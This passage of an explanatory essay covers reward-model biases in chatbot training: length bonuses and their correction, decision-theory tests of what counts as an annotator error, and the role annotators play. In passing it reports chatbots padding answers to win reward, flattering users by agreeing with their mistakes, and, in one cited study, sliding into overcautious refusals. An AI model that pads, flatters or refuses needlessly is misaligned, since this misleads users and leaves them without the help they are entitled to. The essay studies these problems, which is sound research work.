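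Both parts of this example occur in real systems. Earlier research cited by Lamparth's group found that language models can write longer answers when they are unsure, and Fein's results show that reward models penalize hedging. Length can also be linked to sycophancy. Among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage such endorsements, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

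### What a fixed dataset can't reveal

Lamparth's group classify corrections by what happens to the trained chatbot's true quality and to unwanted features that the correction didn't target.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

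They add that whether a correction works can depend on the data used to estimate it. For example, a length penalty fitted to human choices might succeed where one fitted to AI judgments fails.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers that other models wrote. Lamparth's group prove that such a test can't always distinguish success from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection. We can adapt their proof to the example above by adding accuracy as a third feature, uncorrelated with confidence. Four chatbots differ only in how length relates to accuracy and confidence in their starting answers. In each case, the developer removes the same length bonus of 0.10 from the same reward model, with τ = 0.1.

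| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so every test score is the same too. Knowing the true quality of each test answer wouldn't help tell the cases apart, because they differ in what each chatbot writes.

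Tests that only check rankings also can't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training in the same way as doubling τ. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a correction can accidentally strengthen or weaken optimization.

Fixed tests still have some use despite the theorem. In an experiment led by Xueru Wen, ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. A developer can also estimate the effects of training by taking test answers from the chatbot before training it and reweighting them by e^(r/τ). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the chatbot rarely writes at first.

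### Thirty papers and a better test

Lamparth's group then reviewed 30 papers on correcting reward models or related training methods. Five of the methods reduced quality in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the group's own tests with 64 answers per prompt. Another twelve papers reported better chatbots but didn't measure enough of the other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on a chatbot's quality. None of the 30 measured whether the trained chatbot had become more confident.

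This doesn't show that the methods failed, and some of the twelve may well be clean successes. But a developer who wants to claim success should provide more evidence. The table lists the main recommendations of Lamparth's group, and its last row adds one suggested by Bu's results.

| Evidence | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Quality of the chatbot's answers, judged independently of the reward model | Harm that reward-model tests miss |
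| Changes in the chatbot's length, confidence and sycophancy | Substitution |
| Results from at least two different starting chatbots | A correction that helps one chatbot and harms another |
| Corrections estimated from both human and AI judgments | Dependence on who supplied the data |
| Correlations among answers to the same prompt | A bias hidden by pooling prompts |
| The spread of reward scores before and after | An accidental change in the strength of optimization |
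| Results at partial strength | A correction that is simply too strong |
| Separate results for prompts that call for long answers | Loss of useful detail |

Testing a correction at partial strength helps explain why it failed at full strength. If removing half of the length bonus improves the chatbot but removing all of it makes the chatbot worse, the developer can use the weaker correction. If no strength helps, length probably carried information that was useful for training the chatbot.

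These checks cost more than running a benchmark, but a developer can do many of them with best-of-N selection before paying for a full training run. The results still cover only the features the developer measured. A 2025 study led by Yuchun Miao reported that chatbots trained with a length penalty drifted into overcautious refusals. A check limited to length, confidence and sycophancy could miss that change.

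### Who decides what is spurious

All of these methods require the developer to decide in advance which features are spurious. Depending on the method, the developer chooses what to subtract, what GPT-4o adds to the losing answers, or which two groups of answers define a direction. Lamparth's group define a feature as spurious if it adds no information about an answer's true quality once the answer's other features are known. They acknowledge that preference data can't fully identify such features.

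That decision is easy to defend in Fein's maths test, because a correct answer should score higher than a wrong one, whatever their lengths. But the correction also changes the scores when both answers are correct. A pupil who is stuck may prefer the 477-word solution, while one checking homework may prefer the 171-word one. The answer key can't be used to decide which solution the reward model should favour.

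## Which deviations count as errors

A pupil who prefers the 477-word solution to the 171-word one has not made a mathematical mistake, so calling that preference an error requires some other standard. The economists, psychologists and AI researchers in this dispute have used at least five.

| A choice is an error if it... | Best argument for this criterion | A case that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
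| breaks a rule of consistency | We can detect it without knowing what the person wants | An annotator who always prefers the wrong date is perfectly consistent |
| rests on a false belief | The person's own aim supplies the standard | An annotator wrongly thinks a doctor wrote the clearer answer, but would choose it anyway |
| responds to an irrelevant feature | Researchers can vary the feature at random and measure its effect | A feature with no value of its own can be a sign of something valuable |
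| defeats the person's own aims | Results matter more than how someone reached the choice | A sensible choice can turn out badly through bad luck |
| fails reflective endorsement, meaning the person would take it back once informed | The person has the last word, even on matters of taste | Someone can hear the Linda problem explained and still insist on the wrong answer |

The annotator who picks the confident answer with the wrong year for the bridge has made an error by every criterion except consistency, which is probably why nobody defends the choice. Choices influenced by length, wording or flattery are harder to classify because they are errors by some criteria but not others.

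### Savage corrects himself

Decision theorists call their consistency rules axioms. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. A practical argument for this rule is that breaking it can lose a person money. Someone who instead prefers C to A might pay a dollar to swap B for A, another to swap A for C and a third to swap C for B. They would then have B again and be three dollars poorer.

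Not every axiom has such an obvious defence. In May 1952 the statistician Leonard Savage presented a set of axioms at a symposium in Paris, and over lunch the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices between gambles. *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) examines how Savage responded. Allais described the gambles by their probabilities, but they are easier to compare as prizes on 100 lottery tickets, one of which will be drawn.

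| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage, like many people, preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. It seems foolish to risk a certain fortune for a bigger one, but when you will probably win nothing anyway, you may as well try for the larger prize.

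These two preferences can't both maximize expected utility. Let nothing be worth 0, $2,500,000 be worth 1, and $500,000 be worth u. Then

gamble 1 over gamble 2: u > 0.10 + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.10

gamble 4 over gamble 3: 0.10 > 0.11u

No value of u satisfies both, and the table shows why. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble you choose from a pair, so Savage's theory treats them as irrelevant. On the other 11 tickets, the choice between gambles 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between gambles 3 and 4. After reconsidering the gambles, Savage switched to gamble 3 and wrote, "I have corrected an error", though he admitted that his original preferences still had some intuitive attraction.

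Savage couldn't have learned from the axiom alone which preference to change, because switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2 would have been equally consistent. He decided on reflection that gamble 4 was the mistake, so his correction relied heavily on reflective endorsement as well as on the axiom criterion. Dietrich and colleagues make a similar point about someone with circular preferences. At least one of the three choices has to change to make the preferences consistent, but an economist can't tell which one from the circle alone. A developer is in the same position when an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

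Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage's idea of correcting an error makes sense but doesn't support behavioural scientists who claim to identify and counteract errors in other people's preferences. Savage reasoned from principles that seemed right to him and changed his own choice, so nobody had to guess what he would think on reflection.

Allais did not regard the original choices as a slip either. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasizes that Allais meant the example as an argument about how a rational person would choose, not just a report of how real people do. One defense of these choices is that certainty is worth something in itself. Ending up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed $500,000 is arguably a worse outcome than ending up with nothing after a long shot, although expected utility theory counts the two as the same. Tan and colleagues also reject the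 idea that a rational agent must follow the theory.

### Whether other people do what Savage did

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether ordinary people react to their own inconsistencies as Savage did. Their 110 participants were mostly students at Ohio State University. They first saw six axioms, drawn as diagrams, and decided whether to have each one applied to a later choice or to make that choice themselves. Real money depended on the decision. The researchers also included the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A", to test whether participants would accept any rule they were offered.

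People accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Accepting an axiom didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it.

Finally, the researchers showed participants each case where their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. The table gives the percentage of violations that ended in each way. The rest ended in some mixture.

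| Rule | Violations | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Under the rule about irrelevant alternatives, if you choose A from A, B and C, you should also choose A when C is unavailable. Independence and branch independence are closest to Savage's reasoning. Independence means that a preference shouldn't change when you mix the same third lottery into both options. Branch independence means that it shouldn't change when you replace a part that both options share with another shared part, which is how the two halves of Allais's example differ.

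Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person wouldn't keep it after understanding the axiom and what they chose. By this definition, about half of the violations were mistaken lottery choices. This is the best evidence that people sometimes want to correct their inconsistencies, but the share varies a great deal between axioms, and was only about a third for independence, the axiom that Allais's example challenges.

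A follow-up with 500 people online tested only the independence axiom. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of the cases where they had broken it, and the rate was the same for its opposite. Revising a choice to fit an axiom is poor evidence of insight if people would have revised just as readily to fit a senseless rule. People who scored above average on a test of reflective thinking were about as likely to drop the real axiom as to change their choices. Those who scored below average changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%.

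Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time. They found that people revised their choices to fit the axiom more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Some of the other comparisons had little chance of finding a difference. For example, participants had violated the opposite of branch independence only eight times. But Bayle and colleagues point to experiments in which people kept violating independence after reading Savage's argument for it. Their new experiment, with 451 people online, confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though the effects were smaller.

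Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. If so, leaving a conflict alone doesn't always mean endorsing it. People may also leave conflicts alone because they are tired. In a version of the study where making your own choice cost a dollar, people left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

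The rule about irrelevant alternatives matters for reward models because the Bradley-Terry model assumes it. An annotator who prefers answer A to answer B, but picks B when a poor third answer is added, would probably revise that choice. A circle among one annotator's choices is a similar case, but nobody made a mistake in the circle among Ana, Ben and Cleo.

Developers could use the same procedure to test less abstract rules. For example, they could ask annotators whether they accept "an answer's place on the screen shouldn't affect my choice" and "repeating a point shouldn't count in an answer's favour", then show them any of their choices that conflict with the rules they accepted. If annotators changed their choices to fit the rule about repetition, and rarely changed them to fit the opposite rule, the developer would have good reason to treat the part of the length effect caused by repetition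 as an error by the annotators' own standard.

### When the wording is a clue

Description invariance is the rule that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. By this rule, anyone who prefers a treatment described by its survival rate to the same treatment described by its mortality rate makes an error, because the difference in wording seems irrelevant.

The psychologists Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* that this leaves out the person who chose the words. Two statements can be logically equivalent, so that one is true whenever the other is, and still convey different information. In an example from their encyclopedia entry, *Framing Effects*, people are more likely to mention a research team's success rate if the team is generally impressive, and its failure rate if it isn't.

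Suppose half of all teams with a 60% success rate are strong for their field. People describe 80% of the strong teams by their successes, but only 40% of the weak ones. If you hear about a team's successes, the chance that it is strong is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

If you hear about its failures, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

You would be right to give more money to a team described as having "60% success" than to one described as having "40% failure", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Sher and McKenzie show in *Framing effects and rationality* that if speakers are more likely to use a description when some condition holds, hearing that description makes the condition more probable. They have strong evidence that this happens when people describe a single quality, such as a success rate, but are less sure that it explains framing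 effects in choices between gambles.

The same reasoning applies to the wording of the questions developers ask. An annotator who reads "How dangerous is this prompt?" may infer that the developer is worried about physical harm, while "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" suggests a wider concern that includes insults. Giving different ratings is then a reasonable attempt to answer the question the developer seems to have in mind, and it would be unfair to call the annotator irrational. The developer may still want a better question, because the reward model will learn from the ratings that the wording produced.

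Even an answer's position can be a clue to its quality. Search engines put the most useful results first, so someone new to annotation tools might assume that the first answer is there for a reason. Developers can correct this assumption by telling annotators that the software shuffles the answers. An annotator who knows this and still favours whichever answer comes first is responding to a position that carries no information.

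McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add that people may not have a complete ranking of the options that wording could distort. Suppose an annotator thinks a point of accuracy is worth between two and three points of warmth. An answer that scores 5 for both is better than one that scores 4 for accuracy and 6 for warmth, because one extra point of warmth doesn't make up for the lost point of accuracy. But if the second answer scores 7.5 for warmth, the annotator's values don't determine which answer is better. They might choose one answer under one wording and the other under another, and neither choice would be worse by their own standards.

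This is like the constructed preferences described earlier, but it adds a reason not to call them defective. No principle of rationality requires anyone to know whether a point of accuracy is worth exactly 2.4 points of warmth. A reward model needs an exact number anyway, so if the annotator's values don't determine one, the developer, the wording or chance will.

People often don't endorse description invariance on reflection either. McKenzie and colleagues report that participants often saw nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames, and that arguments for and against the principle had little effect on their views. If a response counts as an error only when people reject it on reflection, many framing effects aren't errors. Sarah Fisher argues that people may also not realise that two descriptions are equivalent, in which case reacting differently to them needn't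 be irrational.

### Shortcuts and the places where they work

McKenzie and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychologist David Funder, who used "error" for a failure to meet a standard in an artificial task and "mistake" for a bad judgment with consequences in real life. (Elsewhere in this dispute, people use the two words interchangeably.) Their example is a drawing of two tables. The tabletops have the same dimensions on the page, but one looks longer and narrower because it appears to extend into the distance. The same habit of seeing helps us judge the size of real tables. A man who lost his sight at three and regained some of it through surgery forty years later wasn't fooled by the drawing, because he had trouble seeing depth.

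The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made the best-known case for judging mental shortcuts only in relation to the environment where people use them. Someone who relies on one cue and ignores most of the available information can do well if that cue is reliable, and may do better than someone who tries to weigh everything and gets confused. Tan and colleagues cite Gigerenzer in arguing that many everyday decisions are too complicated to solve exactly, so it makes little sense to measure people against a perfect calculation.

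Length can be an excellent cue to quality in some settings. In *JudgmentBench*, the better of two outputs was almost always the longer one, but people picked it only about two-thirds of the time. They would have done much better by always choosing the longer output without reading either. We can't infer from this how reliable length is elsewhere, because the researchers wrote the outputs to differ in quality. Still, Karl's habit of trusting longer answers could serve his own aims well.

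Whether Karl's choices are mistakes depends partly on what developers do with them, because training can change how well length indicates quality. When a person writes a long answer, the length is some evidence of effort, since each extra paragraph takes time. A chatbot can produce extra paragraphs almost instantly, and training it on a reward that favours length encourages this even when the extra text adds nothing. Suppose longer answers are better in 80% of pairs before training and in 50% afterwards. Karl's habit of choosing the longer answer would go from fairly reliable to useless, although Karl had not changed.

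Gigerenzer's argument is therefore a better defence of annotators' shortcuts than of leaving their choices uncorrected. Karl may be wise to judge by length when he has twenty seconds, but the reward model doesn't need his shortcut if it can learn to recognise the quality that length indicated.

### What annotators are there to do

So far we have assumed that an annotator's choice should be judged by the annotator's own standards. Coyne (2026) questions this assumption in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* by asking what role annotators have. They may extend the judgment of the system's designers to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave, as a randomly chosen assembly might decide on behalf of the public.

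Coyne doesn't analyse the length effect, but the roles lead to different conclusions about it. Suppose again that 60% of annotators choose the longer of two answers.

| Annotators' role | What they should do | Verdict on the 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Choose as the designers would | An error if the designers want short answers, even if every annotator sincerely likes long ones |
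| Give evidence about facts | Say which answer is more accurate | An error if the longer answer isn't more accurate |
| Give evidence about a community's preferences | Represent what people in the community like | Not an error if the community is also split 60:40 |
| Exercise authority | Decide what the system should do | Not an error, even if the designers disagree |

Rosa, who enjoys long answers, makes an error if her job is to apply a company's policy of brevity, but not if the company wants to learn what people like. Karl's misplaced trust in length is an error if he is judging accuracy. If he instead has authority over the decision, his vote counts even though it rests on a misunderstanding, as it would in an election, although one might still want to inform him first.

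The annotators' role also affects how developers should combine their choices. If each of 101 annotators independently has a 60% chance of recognising the more accurate answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This reasoning, which underlies the Condorcet jury theorem, supports keeping only the majority's verdict on a factual question. But if a shared bias lowers each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. When annotators' choices are evidence of community preferences, Coyne recommends keeping the percentages, because the developer wants to know the 60:40 split itself. A chatbot that writes the long answer 98% of the time would then misrepresent the evidence. When annotators have the authority to decide, the same chatbot might be carrying out a legitimate decision, since majority rule is a common way to settle disagreements.

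Projects have given annotators different roles. Coyne notes that OpenAI's researchers described themselves as aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and chose annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them. In its early work, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Many projects never make the role clear. An annotator told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to follow company policy, their own judgment or public opinion.

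Some roles can't be combined. Annotators can't have independent authority, for example, if the company dismisses those who disagree with it. Coyne warns that a company may advertise one role for annotators while giving them another, which makes it look less responsible for its chatbot's behaviour than it is. A developer who subtracts a length bonus and then describes the result as what people prefer could be criticised for this.

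Coyne proposes dividing annotation by subject and collecting each kind of judgment in a way that suits it. Judgments of factual accuracy require evidence, judgments of offensiveness require evidence about community standards, and judgments about whether a chatbot should take sides in politics require authority. On style, Coyne mostly favours the designers' judgment, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound and no moral duty to consult the public about tone.

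If length is a matter of style, a company may shorten its chatbot's answers without claiming that anyone made an error. That is more honest than inventing a bias, but it works only for differences in length that are purely stylistic. When a longer medical answer includes a warning that the shorter one omits, the difference affects safety and completeness, so the company can't choose between them on style alone.

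### A standard for the assistant

Tan and colleagues think an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its social role, rather than to satisfy preferences. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, while a system with a narrower job should meet the criteria for that job. They also think the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

Their main reason is that preferences change over time and conflict between contexts, so "what the user prefers" often has no stable meaning. They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values can't be traded against each other at a fixed rate. A single reward is therefore suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trades. They add that developers tend to confuse an annotator's judgment that an answer violates a norm,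 such as honesty, with a judgment about which answer the annotator likes better overall. Reward models usually treat the two alike.

A good tutor gives the 477-word maths solution to a pupil who is stuck and the short one to a pupil who is checking homework. The tutor can choose without knowing which solution most people prefer, or whether those who prefer the longer one are biased. A chatbot that pads every answer to the same length fails as a tutor, and we can say so without claiming that any annotator made an error.

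This approach has an advantage over the five criteria when preferences are unstable, since there can be a right way to do a job even if nobody has a settled preference about it. But someone still has to judge whether an answer meets the standard. Annotators who mistake length for care when choosing between answers may make the same mistake when asked which answer has a more suitable level of detail. The standard could also be difficult to negotiate. People who agree that a good assistant is "honest and considerate" may disagree about what it should tell a nervous beginner who has written a bad poem.

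Such standards need not replace preference data entirely. Annotators who know the standard can report whether an answer meets it, which fits the evidence role that Coyne describes. How much they like the answer would be separate information, useful for matters the standard leaves open.

### The criteria applied to five biases

The table applies each criterion to the main effects researchers have found in annotators' choices. "Order" means the positions of the two answers on the screen, and "anchoring" means following a label an AI system suggested.

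| | Inconsistent? | False belief? | Irrelevant feature? | Defeats own aims? | Taken back on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Yes, if the choice changes when the answers swap places | Only if annotators think the order means something | Yes, once they know it is random | Yes, when a better answer loses | Very probably |
| Wording | Yes, if the descriptions are equivalent | Sometimes, if annotators misread the question | Not if the wording is a clue to what the question means | Depends on what they were trying to judge | Often not |
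| Anchoring | Yes, if a random suggestion changes the label | Yes, if they overestimate the AI system's accuracy | Not if its suggestions are usually right | Yes, when they accept a wrong label | Probably, once they see that the label is wrong |
| Length | No, for someone who always picks the longer answer | Yes for Karl, no for Rosa | Padding may be, information isn't | Yes, when someone wants accuracy and gets padding | Probably by Karl, not by Rosa |
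| Agreement with the user | No, for someone who always prefers it | Yes, if they share the user's factual mistake | Yes for accuracy, not always for comfort | Depends on whether they wanted comfort or advice | Varies with the person and the result |

Favoring an answer because of its position is the easiest case, since it is an error by nearly every criterion and shuffling the answers removes most of its effect on the reward without overruling anyone. Anchoring on a suggested label is almost as clearly an error when the suggestion is wrong, but a good suggestion can remind annotators of something they would have missed, and those who change a label for that reason have learned something.

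Wording effects are the clearest example of a conflict between criteria. Annotators whose answers change with the wording of a question violate description invariance, the rule that equivalent descriptions should get the same judgment, but they may stand by their answers after reflection. A developer who then treats the effect as an error relies on an axiom that the annotators may not accept. Choosing a better question is easier to justify, because the developer has to choose some question anyway.

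The verdict on length varies within a single row. Consistency doesn't help distinguish errors from preferences here, and the other four criteria depend on facts about the annotator that the choice doesn't reveal. A developer who applies the same correction to everyone has to accept some of Karl's errors or override some of Rosa's preferences.

### Flattery and the user's own aims

Agreement is the hardest of the five to judge. When a user gives the wrong year for the bridge's opening and the chatbot agrees, an annotator who wanted the truth but preferred that answer has made a mistake. But many flattering answers contain no false statement. A user who describes a plan to leave a job and open a café may prefer "This is a brave and exciting step" to a list of questions about rent, and encouragement may be what they wanted.

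A person's own aims seem the most suitable criterion here, but those aims can conflict. The café owner wants to feel confident today and to avoid losing their savings next year. McKenzie and colleagues describe similar conflicts, in which someone endorses two ways of evaluating their options and has no principle for deciding between them. When the owner rates a response quickly, they probably give more weight to feeling confident because they can already feel that effect. That gives a developer some reason to distrust the rating, but it doesn't prove that the owner would trade encouragement for caution.

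The GPT-4o episode can't settle this, but an experiment that followed the same people over time could test it directly. Researchers could ask users facing a real decision to write down what they hope to get from the conversation, then randomly assign them a flattering or a candid chatbot. Users would rate the conversation right after it ended, and a month or more later they would say whether it had helped with their original aims and which kind of chatbot they would choose next time.

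If users randomly assigned to receive flattery gave higher ratings at first but made less progress toward their own aims than the other group, their ratings would be a poor guide to what served them. Random assignment matters because people who seek out flattery may already be struggling. The researchers should also compare the two groups' overall results, because the failure of one encouraged user's café doesn't show that encouragement was bad advice.

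People who did worse might still prefer the flattering chatbot after seeing the results. Their choice would fail the test of aims but pass the test of reflection. They may have cared more about feeling supported than they had said at the start, or they may not want to admit that the chatbot misled them. Neither test distinguishes between these explanations, but it would help to ask people who hadn't used either chatbot which they would choose after seeing the same results.

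Some flattery harms people other than the user. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with their sister, and the chatbot says the user was right. A good assistant would probably have asked what the sister thought, but the user feels better, never apologises, and years later still thinks it was a good answer. The user's high rating may contain no error by any of the five criteria, because each criterion concerns only the person who made the choice.
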